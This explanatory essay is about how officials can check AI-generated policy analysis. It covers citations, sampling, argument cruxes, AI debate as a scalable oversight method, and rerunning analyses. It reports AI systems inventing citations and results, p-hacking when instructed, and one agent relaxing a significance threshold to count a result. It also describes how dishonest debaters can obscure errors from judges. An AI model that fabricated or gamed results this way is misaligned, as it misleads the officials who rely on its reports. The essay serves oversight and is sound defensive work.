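The new version disclosed that Deloitte had used a generative AI system, Azure OpenAI. Fortune (2025) reports that the firm had to refund part of the fee but maintained that the corrections did not affect the report's findings or recommendations. If so, the invented references never supported the recommendations, and readers who thought they did overestimated how much research lay behind the advice.

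Rudge had the advantage of knowing the people whose work the report supposedly cited, but checking whether a source exists rarely takes expertise. A clerk can look up a paper in a library catalogue or on the journal's website, and a judgment in the court's own records. Each check takes a few minutes, and every reference is worth checking because an invented one also casts doubt on how the author produced the rest.

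Citation errors are common enough to justify the effort of checking. George (2026), in *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity*, cites a 2025 experiment in which GPT-4o invented about one in five of its citations, and nearly two-thirds were either invented or wrong in some detail. It invented citations more often on specialised topics than on familiar ones. George also describes official documents with lower rates. Outside researchers counted 26 incorrect footnotes out of 492 in a report by the European cybersecurity agency ENISA, and journalists found that at least 6 of the 67 academic citations in South Africa's draft AI policy were fabricated. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its rate may not apply to current systems. None of these figures measures how often a real, correctly described source supports the sentence that cites it.

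An audit of a KPMG report on AI agents came closer to measuring that. GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, found that only five of the report's 45 citations correctly pointed to the cited source. It judged nearly half of the report's claims false, unsupported or attributed to the wrong source, according to The Indian Express' *KPMG retracts agentic AI study after researchers flag hallucinations, fake citations*. For example, the report described a chatbot called Sara that could change passengers' flights for the airline Emirates, but Sara is a robot assistant that cannot change bookings. GPTZero has a commercial interest in such findings, but UBS, Transport for London and other organisations separately told the press that the report's claims about them were untrue or misleading. KPMG withdrew the report.

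To catch an error like this, the checker has to find the passage and compare it with the sub-claim word by word. Suppose the study cited for Norvik found that deaths on residential streets fell by a quarter, but the report says that deaths in the whole town fell by a quarter. Many readers never open a citation, and one who only glanced at the study would miss the error because the number and subject match. The differences to look for are in place, period, population and certainty. If the source says "may have contributed" and the report says "caused", the source does not support the claim.

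An answer can also cite a source accurately and still be wrong because the source is wrong. Before KPMG withdrew its report, anyone could have cited it accurately for the claim about Sara. TechRadar's *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full* notes that GPTZero worries others, including AI systems, have done so. The checker should therefore trace a figure back to whoever measured it and see whether they have since corrected or withdrawn it. Sources that repeat the same original should count as one. Comparing a publisher's figures with each other also helps. KPMG's report put the share of chief executives who ranked AI as their top investment priority at just over 55%, while the firm's own survey from the same month put it at 71%.

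Judging reliability takes more knowledge than the other two tests do. A clerk can confirm that a road-safety study exists and reports a 25% fall, but may need a statistician to judge whether the study could distinguish the effect of the limit from ordinary variation between years.

### What a random sample can and cannot catch

The natural shortcut with a long report is to check a sample of its claims. In the invented case, suppose that the AI system's full report on the speed limit contains 200 factual claims, of which 10 are false. An official checks 30 at random. She misses all the errors only if all 10 lie among the 170 claims that she leaves alone, and the probability of that is

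(170/200) × (169/199) × … × (161/191) ≈ 0.19

She therefore has about an 81% chance of finding at least one false claim, assuming she recognises every false claim she checks. If she recognises only four out of five, that chance falls to about 73%.

A single false claim is much harder to find. The official misses it whenever it is among the 170 unchecked claims, which happens 85% of the time. The table gives both probabilities for other sample sizes, assuming each claim takes ten minutes to check.

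| Claims checked out of 200 | Time needed | Chance of missing all 10 false claims | Chance of missing 1 false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 hour 40 minutes | 59% | 95% |
| 30 | 5 hours | 19% | 85% |
| 50 | 8 hours 20 minutes | 5% | 75% |
| 100 | 16 hours 40 minutes | Under 0.1% | 50% |

Sampling can put a plausible upper limit on the error rate. If 18 of the 200 claims were false, a random sample of 30 would contain none of them less than 5% of the time. An official who finds no errors in 30 claims therefore has good reason to think that fewer than 18 of the claims, or 9%, are false. This calculation works only if she draws the sample at random after the report is final. If the system or its developer can predict which claims she will check, finding no errors is very weak evidence about the rest.

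The same arithmetic applies to footnotes, so spot checks quickly expose a text that is largely invented but often miss the errors in one that is mostly sound. Given GPTZero's count, checking two random citations from the KPMG report would have exposed a problem about 99% of the time. In the ENISA report, about one footnote in nineteen was wrong, so checking ten at random would have found no errors 58% of the time.

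A report with a low error rate can still mislead if its recommendation depends on a false claim. Suppose that 199 of the 200 claims in the speed-limit report are true, but the report says that deaths vary with the fourth power of mean speed when the studies it cites show the second power. Correcting that error would reduce the predicted fall in deaths from 20% to about 11%, or from 120 a year to 65, and raise the cost of each death prevented from 5 million euros to about 9 million. To have a 95% chance of catching the error by random sampling, the official would need to check 190 of the 200 claims. She would do better to work out first which claims the recommendation depends on, check all of those, and sample the rest.

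## Finding the claims on which a contested conclusion depends

An official who wants to check the claims that matter most needs to know how the conclusion would change if each claim were wrong. A crux is a sub-claim whose reversal would reverse the conclusion. To find the cruxes, she can write out the argument as a map, then vary its premises.

### Mapping the argument

The evaluator starts with the conclusion and lists beneath it everything that must be true for it to follow. She then does the same for each item on the list, and stops when she reaches statements that somebody could check or that express a preference.

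Labelling each premise by kind helps because different kinds need different evidence. In the invented speed-limit case, the current number of deaths is a factual premise, the link between speed and deaths is causal, and the expected fall in mean speed is predictive. The price put on an hour of travel is a value premise. Ordinary sentences often mix these kinds. For example, "A lower limit is a cheap way to save lives" combines a causal claim about the limit with a judgement about how much is worth paying to save a life.

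Arguments also depend on premises that nobody has written down. The system's advice assumes a maximum that the ministry would pay to prevent a death, without stating it. It also assumes that drivers won't move to faster roads outside the cities, where a crash is more likely to kill. Opponents of a proposal tend to be better than its supporters at finding such premises, so the official should ask one of them to read the map before she uses it.

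### Varying the premises

To continue the invented case, suppose that the ministry would pay up to 7 million euros to prevent a death. The system's figures imply that

cost per death prevented = (extra hours × value of an hour) / (current deaths × (1 − (42.5/45)ⁿ))

where n is the exponent that links deaths to mean speed. Before rounding, this gives 123 deaths prevented and 4.9 million euros each. The table shows what happens when one premise changes.

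| Change to the invented case | Kind of premise | Deaths prevented a year | Cost per death prevented | Below 7 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 123 | 4.9 million euros | Yes |
| 570 current deaths instead of 600 | Factual | 116 | 5.2 million euros | Yes |
| Exponent of 2 instead of 4 | Causal | 65 | 9.3 million euros | No |
| Mean speed falls by half as much | Predictive | 64 | 4.6 million euros | Yes |
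| An hour is worth 15 euros instead of 10 | Value | 123 | 7.3 million euros | No |

A 5% error in the number of deaths barely matters. The recommendation would change only if the true number were below about 420, and a casualty register is very unlikely to be that wrong. The recommendation would also change if the exponent were below about 2.7. If respectable studies put the exponent between 2 and 4, it is a crux, and the official should spend most of her time on it. The general method is to work out the value at which the conclusion would change and ask whether that value is plausible.

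The row on mean speed shows why some premises have to change together. If speed falls by half as much, the limit saves about half as many lives, but drivers also lose about 29 million hours instead of 60 million, so the cost per death prevented hardly changes. An official who changed the speed but forgot to change the hours would calculate a cost of 9.4 million euros and mistake the fall in speed for a crux.

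Varying one premise at a time can also miss a problem. With an exponent of 3, each death prevented costs 6.3 million euros, and with an hour worth 12 euros it costs 5.9 million. Neither change alone reverses the recommendation, but together they raise the cost to 7.6 million, enough to reverse it. An evaluator can catch this by testing a few plausible combinations, especially of premises the system could have chosen to suit its conclusion.

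Many public arguments have no formula to vary, so a mediator can instead ask each side which claim would change their minds if it proved false. The best claim to investigate is one that both sides name.

### A $100,000 debate about the origin of COVID-19

The Rootclaim debate of 2023 and 2024 was an unusually serious attempt to settle a public controversy this way. Rootclaim, a project founded by the Israeli entrepreneur Saar Wilf, assigns a number to each piece of evidence and combines the numbers using probability theory. It had concluded that COVID-19 probably came from a laboratory in Wuhan, and Wilf offered to bet $100,000 on any of its conclusions. Peter Miller, a programmer and physics student with no debating experience, accepted. He argued that the virus had spread from animals to people at a market in the city.

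Astral Codex Ten's *Practically-A-Book Review*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, describes the debate in detail. The two sides agreed on two judges, a pharmaceutical entrepreneur with a background in immunology and an applied mathematician with experience in virology. Each judge received $5,000 for about 100 hours. In each of three sessions, both sides argued for an hour and a half and then answered questions for three hours. Both judges decided for Miller. Wilf did not change his mind, and Rootclaim published a new analysis that gave a laboratory origin an even higher probability.

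The verdict does not prove that Miller was right, since nobody knows the true answer, but the debate did identify a crux. The first officially confirmed patient was a vendor at the market. Miller pointed out that only about one in 10,000 residents of Wuhan worked there as vendors, so after a laboratory leak this would have been a remarkable coincidence. Wilf replied that a crowded seafood market was a likely place for an outbreak to surface wherever it began. He put the chance of this at 1% or more, and the chance that a natural outbreak would first appear there at below 3%. On those figures, the market cases favour a natural origin by at most about three to one. Wilf agreed that his opponents' case rested mainly on this point, but neither side could look up the answer, because they disagreed about how likely an event would have been in circumstances that may never have occurred.

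Alexander compared six overall estimates, from Miller, Wilf, the two judges, himself and another viewer. They differed by up to 23 orders of magnitude (a factor of 10²³). Miller's figure accounts for much of that, and in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate*, Alexander accepts that Miller had not meant his most extreme odds seriously. Without Miller's figure, the estimates still differed by about seven orders of magnitude. Those from the judges, Alexander and the other viewer differed by a factor of 50.

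### How dependent evidence produces such gaps

Rootclaim's method multiplies odds:

final odds = starting odds × ratio₁ × ratio₂ × … × ratioₖ

Each ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. Multiplying the ratios is correct only if each one is calculated given the evidence already counted.

Alexander gives an example from the genetics. COVID-19's spike protein contains an unusual version of a feature that helps the virus infect human cells. Perhaps only one in ten scientists engineering such a virus would choose that version, and one in twenty would add the odd extra building block in front of it. The chance of both is one in 200 only if the two choices are independent. A scientist who makes one strange choice may be testing strange designs, and would then be likely to make the other too. If half of those who made the first choice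 would also make the second, the chance of both is one in 20.

These mistakes compound over a long list. Two people might agree that each of twenty pieces of evidence favours a hypothesis by three to one. The first treats them all as independent and gets odds of 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion to one. The second thinks they fall into four groups, and that one piece in each group makes the rest unsurprising, so she counts each group once and gets 3⁴, or 81 to one. Their odds differ by a factor of about 43 million.

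Wilf (2024), in *Rootclaim’s COVID-19 Origins debate results*, also argues that Rootclaim deliberately avoided extreme figures, to allow for mistakes in its own reasoning, while Miller did not, so judges who took something like an average would lean towards Miller. He has a point about extreme odds, because a claim of one in 10,000 is only as reliable as the argument for it. But both judges said that the calculation supplemented their ordinary reasoning. Caution can also go too far. For example, someone who lists 100 ways the sun might fail to rise tomorrow, and gives each a 1% chance, will conclude that it probably won't rise.

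### AI debate

Finding a crux took Wilf, Miller and the judges months of work. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018) that AI systems do this work. Two systems take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The judge can know much less than either system, because each system tries to expose the other's errors.

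*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how a dispute about a large change to a computer program might narrow. One AI system defends the change, and a second claims that a function in the new code returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first traces the function step by step to show that the value is right. The second objects to a single step, which relies on a software library. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the documentation describes a different version from the one in use. The judge then only has to look up which version is installed.

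Tracing a dispute down to a single claim can save the judge a great deal of work. If each claim rests on ten others, for six levels, there are a million claims at the bottom, but the judge examines only one. A false conclusion must rest on a false claim somewhere below it, so an honest opponent can trace the error down to that claim, if they can find it.

### When nobody can find the false step

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on tests in which people debated physics problems in front of human judges. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument that both sides knew was wrong, but neither knew where the error was, so the honest debater couldn't point it out. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

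Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration concerns a very large number known to have prime factors that nobody has found. The dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some value X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater would have to factor the number to know which. He can only say that there is a mistake somewhere, and a dishonest debater can say the same about a sound argument. Barnes and Christiano think a judge could learn to distrust this particular trick, but they found no reliable way to tell the misleading physics arguments from honest ones. Checking a few steps at random rarely helps, just as a sample of 30 claims usually misses a single false claim among 200.

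They conclude that debate can support only arguments that are short enough to search or robust enough to survive a few errors, and that many important decisions have no such argument.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues respond with different rules. One system, the prover, splits its claim into sub-claims. The other, the estimator, gives a probability for each sub-claim instead of having to find the false one. The prover then picks a sub-claim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. The debate continues on that sub-claim until a human judges the last one. The prover earns points only by being right about the direction of the estimator's errors.

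Suppose that exactly one of ten sub-claims is false and neither system can tell which. The estimator can give each sub-claim a 90% chance of being true and still give the conclusion, which needs all ten, a 0% chance. If the prover disputes one of the 90% estimates as too low, it gains 0.1 points nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time. Its average gain is zero, so it no longer benefits from hiding the error.

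The proof that honesty wins relies on several assumptions. An honest prover must be able to answer every sub-claim she raises, and the human's final judgement must be right. The estimator needs somewhat more computing power than the prover and access to the same abilities. Each claim can have only a few sub-claims, because the estimator's work grows exponentially with their number. The argument must also be stable, which means that if each sub-claim has a chance of at most ε of being wrong,

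chance that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

for some fairly small number ρ. If two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, then the claim that most studies favour it has a ρ of 4, because a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn it. A chain of ten necessary links has a ρ of 10. The larger ρ is, and the more levels the debate has, the smaller the reward that the rules guarantee for honesty.

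When an argument is not stable, the prover loses even if she is right. The rules therefore protect the judge from false conclusions but also reject some true ones. This is reasonable for a cautious ministry, but it does not solve the problem that Barnes and Christiano described. An early version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which left an error in the main theorem until three of the authors found and corrected it.

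### Experiments with contested claims

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate on a subject where people already had strong opinions. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, and showed them claims that experts had checked against scientific articles. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical masks. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides for three rounds and answered questions. In others, a single copy argued for one side, which was the wrong side about half the time.

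*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with a total of 507 participants. The debater was Claude Opus 4.5, and the topics were less familiar ones, such as supersonic aircraft. The researchers made sure that about half of the participants began with a mistaken general belief about the topic. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after each kind of session. Guessing would give 50%.

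| Human judges | Debate | Single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, all | 63.2 → 70.1 | 61.4 → 60.0 |
| Those with mainstream views | 64.2 → 71.1 | 63.4 → 55.9 |
| Those with sceptical views | 62.0 → 69.0 | 59.3 → 64.3 |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3 → 57.6 | 51.3 → 48.8 |

Debate did better in every row, although its advantage among sceptics was small enough to be due to chance. The danger of a single adviser is clearest when the adviser argues for the wrong answer to someone who started with the right one. In Rahman and colleagues' study, only 49% of participants in that situation kept the right answer.

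Even so, people who had watched a debate were wrong about 30% of the time in one study and 42% in the other. The debate group in Carro and colleagues' study also started ten points lower than the single-adviser group, which left it more room to improve. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%, but letting them discuss the debate did not improve it further. With AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance.

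A single objection from a critic may do nearly as well as a full debate. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had weaker AI systems judge stronger ones' answers to programming and logic problems. Adding a critic helped in three of five pairings. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge verified the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rebuttals made no measurable difference. Nobody has shown that this carries over to policy questions, but if it does, an official could ask a second system for its best objection and check that.

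AI systems that disagree can also look for the crux together instead of debating. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, had pairs of systems do this on 620 expert-level questions on which they disagreed, and allowed either system to concede. Weaker AI judges then chose the right answer 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% after an ordinary debate. But the systems reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and one judge accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607. That judge was checking very little, and it almost always accepted the answer when both systems agreed on a wrong one. Always trusting the stronger system in each pair would have been right 64.6% of the time, slightly more often than the judges were.

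### When the parts are settled and the dispute is not

Two ministers could accept every number in the speed-limit table and still disagree, because one would pay 7 million euros to prevent a death and the other only 4 million. Checking the traffic model further would not resolve their disagreement, but they would know that it was about how much to spend to prevent a death and could stop debating the exponent.

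Disputants may also reject the map. An opponent of the speed limit might say that the ministry should compare it with more speed cameras, not with doing nothing, or that it matters who loses the 60 million hours. Wilf objected similarly that Miller had won many small disputes without showing that the evidence as a whole favoured him. Alexander sympathised in principle, since a believer in alien visitors might prove that a witness was sober without making it plausible that aliens would cross the galaxy to circle a field in Kansas. But he thought Wilf never managed to explain what the larger picture was in this debate.

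Splitting up a controversy seems to help most with people who have not made up their minds. Alexander went from about even odds of a natural origin to 90%, while Wilf became more certain that he had been right. In Rahman and colleagues' study, debate had the largest advantage among participants who were least sure at the start. They ended up right 77% of the time with debate and 56% with a single adviser.

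Whoever lists the premises behind a conclusion also decides which premises other people will examine. If an AI system wrote both the recommendation and the list of premises it depends on, the official should have someone who opposes the recommendation write a second list without seeing the first. A premise that appears on only one list is a good place to start checking.

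## Rerunning a quantitative analysis from its data and code

In the invented speed-limit case, the recommendation reverses if the exponent linking deaths to mean speed is below about 2.7. That exponent comes from a statistical analysis of many towns, so the official can't look it up in a register. If the AI system estimated it, she needs the data and code behind the estimate. She can then rerun the analysis, read the code, try other reasonable methods and test the result on new data. That order makes sense because the later checks usually take more work and catch errors that a rerun cannot.

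### The Reinhart-Rogoff spreadsheet

In 2010, the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that advanced economies with public debt above 90% of GDP had shrunk by an average of 0.1% a year. US Congressman Paul Ryan, UK Chancellor George Osborne and European Commissioner Olli Rehn cited the work, according to LSE's *Public debt, GDP growth and austerity*, and it became an important argument for austerity.

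Thomas Herndon, a graduate student, tried repeatedly to reproduce Reinhart and Rogoff's figure and failed. One of his professors, Robert Pollin, assumed Herndon was wrong and took about a month to change his mind, according to the World Economic Forum's *A brief guide to the Reinhart-Rogoff discussion* (2013). Herndon then asked Reinhart and Rogoff for their spreadsheets, which they sent in April 2013.

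In *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?*, Herndon, Ash and Pollin (2013) found that Reinhart and Rogoff had excluded some of the available data, made coding errors and weighted the countries inappropriately. After correcting these faults, they calculated average growth of 2.2%.

Weighting can matter as much as the Excel mistake that people mostly remember. Suppose one country spends twenty years above the debt threshold and grows by 3% a year, while another spends one year there and shrinks by 7%. Averaging the two countries equally gives −2%, while averaging all 21 years equally gives about 2.5%. A reader can't tell from the published average alone which method produced it.

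Rerunning the original spreadsheet would have given −0.1% again, so Herndon had to examine how it calculated that figure to find the errors. Even the corrected figure doesn't show whether debt slows growth, because slow growth can also raise debt.

### What the AI system should hand over

An official who asks an AI system for an analysis can demand much more than a spreadsheet. The table lists what she needs in the invented case.

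| Part of the package | What it contains | What she can't find out without it |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data, or the terms for getting access | Casualty records and speed measurements as the statistics office released them | Whether the system dropped or changed records |
| Code | Every step from the raw records to the exponent | How the system calculated the exponent |
| Software environment | The programs and packages used, with version numbers | Whether a different result comes from the software |
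| Plan fixed beforehand | The towns, years and method, and what result would count against the claim | Whether the system chose its method after seeing the results |
| Run log | Every analysis that the system ran, including those it discarded | How many attempts it made |
| Model version and prompts | The exact AI model and all its instructions | Whether someone steered it towards an answer |

Even good journals often fall short on the first row. For *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (2026), the Institute for Replication, which organises teams to recheck published research, examined 110 papers from leading economics and political science journals. Nearly all came with cleaned data and code, but only about 30% also had the raw data and the code that cleaned it. Rerunning the analysis in the other papers would not reveal an error in the cleaning.

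The last row is specific to AI. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) argues that researchers should disclose prompts as well as code and data, because changing the prompt can change the conclusion.

### Rerunning the analysis and reading the code

An analysis is reproducible if someone else gets the same result by running the same code on the same data. SCORE, a US-funded programme involving 865 researchers, tested social and behavioural science papers published between 2009 and 2018. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that data were available for only 24% of a sample of 600 papers. Researchers tested 143 papers and reproduced 74% at least approximately and 54% precisely. These rates were 91% and 77% when the authors had shared both data and code, but 38% and 11% when the researchers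 had to rebuild the dataset from public sources.

The Institute for Replication's teams reproduced about 85% of results. The papers they checked were newer, from 2022 and 2023, and came from journals that require authors to share data and code. The institute warns that the sample is not random and that 85% may be an optimistic upper bound.

A rerun can expose a missing file or a number that the code never produced. In pilot runs by Bertran and colleagues, some AI analysts wrote confident reports with entirely invented results.

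However, a clean rerun is weak evidence that the answer is right, because faulty code makes the same mistake every time. The institute's teams found coding errors in about a quarter of the papers, including many duplicated observations and mislabelled treatment variables. Not all of the errors affected the conclusions, but the teams probably missed others. An AI system can also run its code and fix crashes before delivering it, so a wrong analysis is about as likely to run cleanly as a right one.

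To find such errors, a checker has to compare the code with the written description of the method. In the invented case, she might find that the code averages speeds on all roads, including motorways, although the report refers to "urban" speeds. A second programmer can also rewrite the analysis in different software. Of 23 such attempts in the Institute for Replication's project, three produced major differences and ten minor ones.

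### Varying the choices

Code can be free of errors and still depend on choices that other competent analysts would make differently. A result is robust if it still holds when the same data are analyzed with those other choices.

Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues tested this in 2018 by giving 29 teams the same data and asking whether football referees were more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not. In 2022, Nate Breznau and colleagues reported a similar exercise in which 73 teams tested a hypothesis about immigration and support for social policy and disagreed even about the direction of the effect. Bertran and colleagues attribute such disagreements to reasonable decisions that add up, such as which observations to exclude, rather than to incompetence.

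Later projects tested many papers at once. For SCORE, at least five analysts independently reanalysed each of 100 papers. About 74% of their analyses led to the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found an effect in the opposite direction. Only 34% of the reanalyses came very close to the original estimate of the effect's size. Aczel, Szaszi and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, conclude that nobody should simply assume an analysis done in only one way is robust.

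The Institute for Replication found a similar rate in its 110 papers. When its teams made different reasonable choices, 72% of significant estimates stayed significant in the same direction. The rate fell to 45% when they changed how they measured the outcome. Teams with more coding experience found results less robust, which suggests that a novice could declare a result robust because they did not know what to vary.

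AI systems make such tests much cheaper. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) gave ten years of stock-market data to 150 coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs on their own. The experiment took about 25 hours and cost $1,558, while the study of human teams it imitated had taken the equivalent of 27 years of work.

The agents disagreed too. The middle half of their estimates of annual growth in trading volume spanned 10.7 percentage points. Almost all of this spread arose because some agents measured volume in dollars and others in shares. Among agents that used the same measure, the span was at most 0.25 points. Both measures are defensible, so the disagreement shows readers that "trading volume" needs a definition.

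Written reviews by other AI agents barely reduced the disagreement. Showing the agents the five top-rated reports reduced it sharply, but Gao and Xiao attribute this largely to imitation. An official who gets matching answers from ten agents should therefore check whether they worked separately.

Gao and Xiao then used agents to test ten published papers. One agent listed the choices that other analysts might make, and a second removed the invalid ones before anyone saw a result. A third ran the remaining combinations, and a fourth reviewed its work. The original results of all ten papers were reproduced. However, the main conclusion kept its direction and stayed significant in between 0% and 78% of a paper's valid combinations, and in under 20% for six papers. Five of the ten papers included a claim of robustness that their own data did not support.

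These shares depend heavily on what the second agent accepted as valid. For three papers, it rejected the original authors' main choice. Gao and Xiao do not name the papers, to protect their authors, so outsiders can't judge whether the authors or the agent chose badly.

The official could apply the same method to the exponent. Suppose there are two reasonable ways to measure speed, three to select towns and four to adjust for other causes of death, which makes 24 combinations. If the exponent is above 2.7 in all of them, she can stop worrying about these choices. If it is above 2.7 in only nine, the recommendation depends on which choices are best, and she needs a road-safety specialist to argue for them. Some combinations may be much more sensible than others, so nine out of 24 does not mean a 38% probability that the exponent is high enough.

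### Testing on new data

A pattern can appear in every reasonable analysis of one dataset and still be an accident of that dataset. A result is replicable if it appears again in new data, which is the hardest test to pass.

SCORE researchers tried to replicate 164 papers, and 49% succeeded by the usual standard of a significant result in the same direction. The effects in the new data were typically less than half as large as the originals. The success rate was slightly higher when counted by claim, at 151 of 274, according to *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026). When the Institute for Replication's teams used new data, 87% of significant estimates held up. But their new data often came from later waves of the same survey or a comparable source, which is a milder test, and the papers they tested came from stricter journals.

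SCORE also found that its measures of credibility were only weakly related to one another, so an official can't use an easy rerun as a substitute for new data.

She may be able to arrange the test in advance. In the invented case, the ministry could give the AI system the records of a random two-thirds of the towns and withhold the rest. When the system has finished, an official runs its final code once on the withheld records. This exposes patterns that exist only in the first set of towns, but it misses faults that affect the whole register, such as police forces that under-report crashes. It also fails if the system already has the register, which is likely when the data are public.

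### When AI can try everything

Analysts often call a result statistically significant if data at least as extreme would arise less than 5% of the time when there is no real effect. This threshold assumes a single test. If an analyst runs twenty independent tests of an effect that doesn't exist, the chance that at least one will be significant is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

An analyst who runs twenty tests can report only the one that gave a significant result. The code for that test will rerun perfectly, and a reader will have no sign that the other nineteen existed. Tests on the same data are rarely independent, which usually lowers the chance that at least one gives a false positive, but a coding agent can easily run hundreds.

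A plan fixed in advance solves this by naming the test that counts. That test's chance of a false alarm stays at 5%, however many others the system runs. The official should receive the plan before she releases the data, since a plan written after seeing the results would be useless.

A full log shows how many tests were run, so the official can judge whether a significant result might be due to chance. At a threshold of 0.05, one significant result in twenty is about what chance would produce. The official can also apply the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, here 0.05/20 = 0.0025, to keep the chance of any false alarm at 5% or less.

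Plans and logs both have gaps. A plan can commit the system to a bad method, or be so vague that many analyses would fit it. The system may also know the answer already. Some of the AI analysts that Bertran and colleagues tested on the football data recalled the published findings from their training instead of analysing the data. A log records only what happens where logging is on. Someone can try a question ten times elsewhere and submit the session whose result suits them best, and an agent can drop an approach after looking at a chart, before running any formal test. The ministry can reduce these problems by running the agent on its own computers. It should also compare the final report with the log, since the report can leave out unfavourable results even when the log is complete.

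Bertran and colleagues tested how easily instructions can push an AI analyst towards a conclusion, using about 5,000 analyses of three datasets by four AI models. They told some analysts that the hypothesis was implausible and encouraged others to search for support in ways that amount to p-hacking, which means trying analyses until one is significant. The share that declared the hypothesis supported differed between these two groups by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset. Merely describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible made much less difference.

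An AI auditor read the full record of each run. It rejected more than half of the runs with instructions to seek confirmation and less than a quarter of the others. The instructions still shifted the conclusions among the runs it approved.

*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) reports a smaller effect. Researchers told two coding agents to choose whichever defensible approach gave the result closest to the hypothesis. The share of significant estimates in the favoured direction rose from 19% to 26% for one agent and from 23% to 25% for the other, and both changes could be due to chance. But the first agent also changed its verdicts, and in one run it relaxed its threshold to count a result that was not significant by the usual standard. Rerunning the analysis would not expose this, so the plan should also state what result would count as support.

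*Inference after coding agents* (2026) warns that an agent's caution about p-hacking gives no statistical guarantee. It proposes replaying the agent many times on random parts of the data to estimate how much more often the agent selects an analysis when the result looks favourable. A checker can then correct the reported statistics for that tendency. Such replays are hardly possible with a human analyst, who would remember the earlier attempts. The replays also require the same model and prompts, so they may become impossible if the developer withdraws the model.

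### AI systems as reproducers

If AI systems can rerun each other's analyses reliably, many of these checks will become routine. For *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (2026), which first appeared as a working paper in 2025, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Each team had seven hours to reproduce results from a published paper, find coding errors and propose further tests. Some teams used no AI, and some used ChatGPT as they liked. In the AI-led teams, members could not read the paper, data or code themselves and had to rely on ChatGPT's guidance.

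| Outcome | No AI | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Teams that proposed at least one good robustness test | 100% | 100% | 83% |

The 37% is out of date. The experiment used GPT-4 and GPT-4o in 2024, and by 2026 the agents in Gao and Xiao's study had reproduced all ten papers they tried. The finding in the middle column may stay relevant for longer. Researchers with an AI assistant reproduced results about as often as those without one, but found fewer than half as many major errors. Perhaps they trusted the assistant to notice problems, although the experiment can't show why. An official who uses AI to rerun an analysis should still read the code that produces the crux.

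Human checking is also affordable for important decisions. Brodeur and colleagues cite an average cost of about $365 to reproduce a study at ten leading economics journals. Testing robustness takes longer, an average of 13 working days per paper for the Institute for Replication's teams.

### AI systems as researchers

In January 2026, the Stanford political scientist Andy Hall had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, extend a paper he had co-written on universal postal voting. The original paper covered California, Utah and Washington up to 2018 and found that sending every voter a postal ballot did not favour either party. The agent reproduced the original estimates, collected data up to 2024 and wrote a new paper in less than an hour.

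Graham Straus, a doctoral student, then rebuilt the extension by hand. In Straus and Hall (2026), *How Accurately Did Claude Code Replicate and Extend A Published Political Science Paper?*, he reports that the agent correctly dated the change in 29 of the 30 California counties that had adopted a new voting law. It got the thirtieth wrong, a mistake Straus had also made at first because the official website was unclear. The agent also missed several elections for governor and senator in Utah and Washington. These omissions made little difference to its main estimate of the Democratic gain, which was 0.3 percentage points, compared with 0.4 in Straus's version.

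Straus found a more serious problem in the definition of postal voting. The agent counted a California county as having changed only when it adopted the voting law, but the state had sent postal ballots to all voters in 2020 and later made this permanent. When Straus counted every California county as having postal voting from 2020 onwards, the estimated gain rose to 0.9 points. That version has its own weakness, because after 2020 it leaves no counties without postal voting to compare with the rest. Straus had to know what California had done in 2020 to find the problem, since the agent's code applied its definition consistently and rerunning it could not have exposed the issue.

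He also judged the agent's entirely new analyses to be much weaker, and he could not fully work out how it had produced one of them. It had kept poor records of its data collection, possibly because the prompt didn't ask for them clearly enough. Straus and Hall nevertheless call the main extension "remarkably good". Straus carried out the audit independently, but Hall, who had commissioned the AI paper, co-wrote that assessment. Hall has since made a tool that lets readers change the design choices themselves, according to the Niskanen Center's *Can AI 'vibe research' replace social science?*

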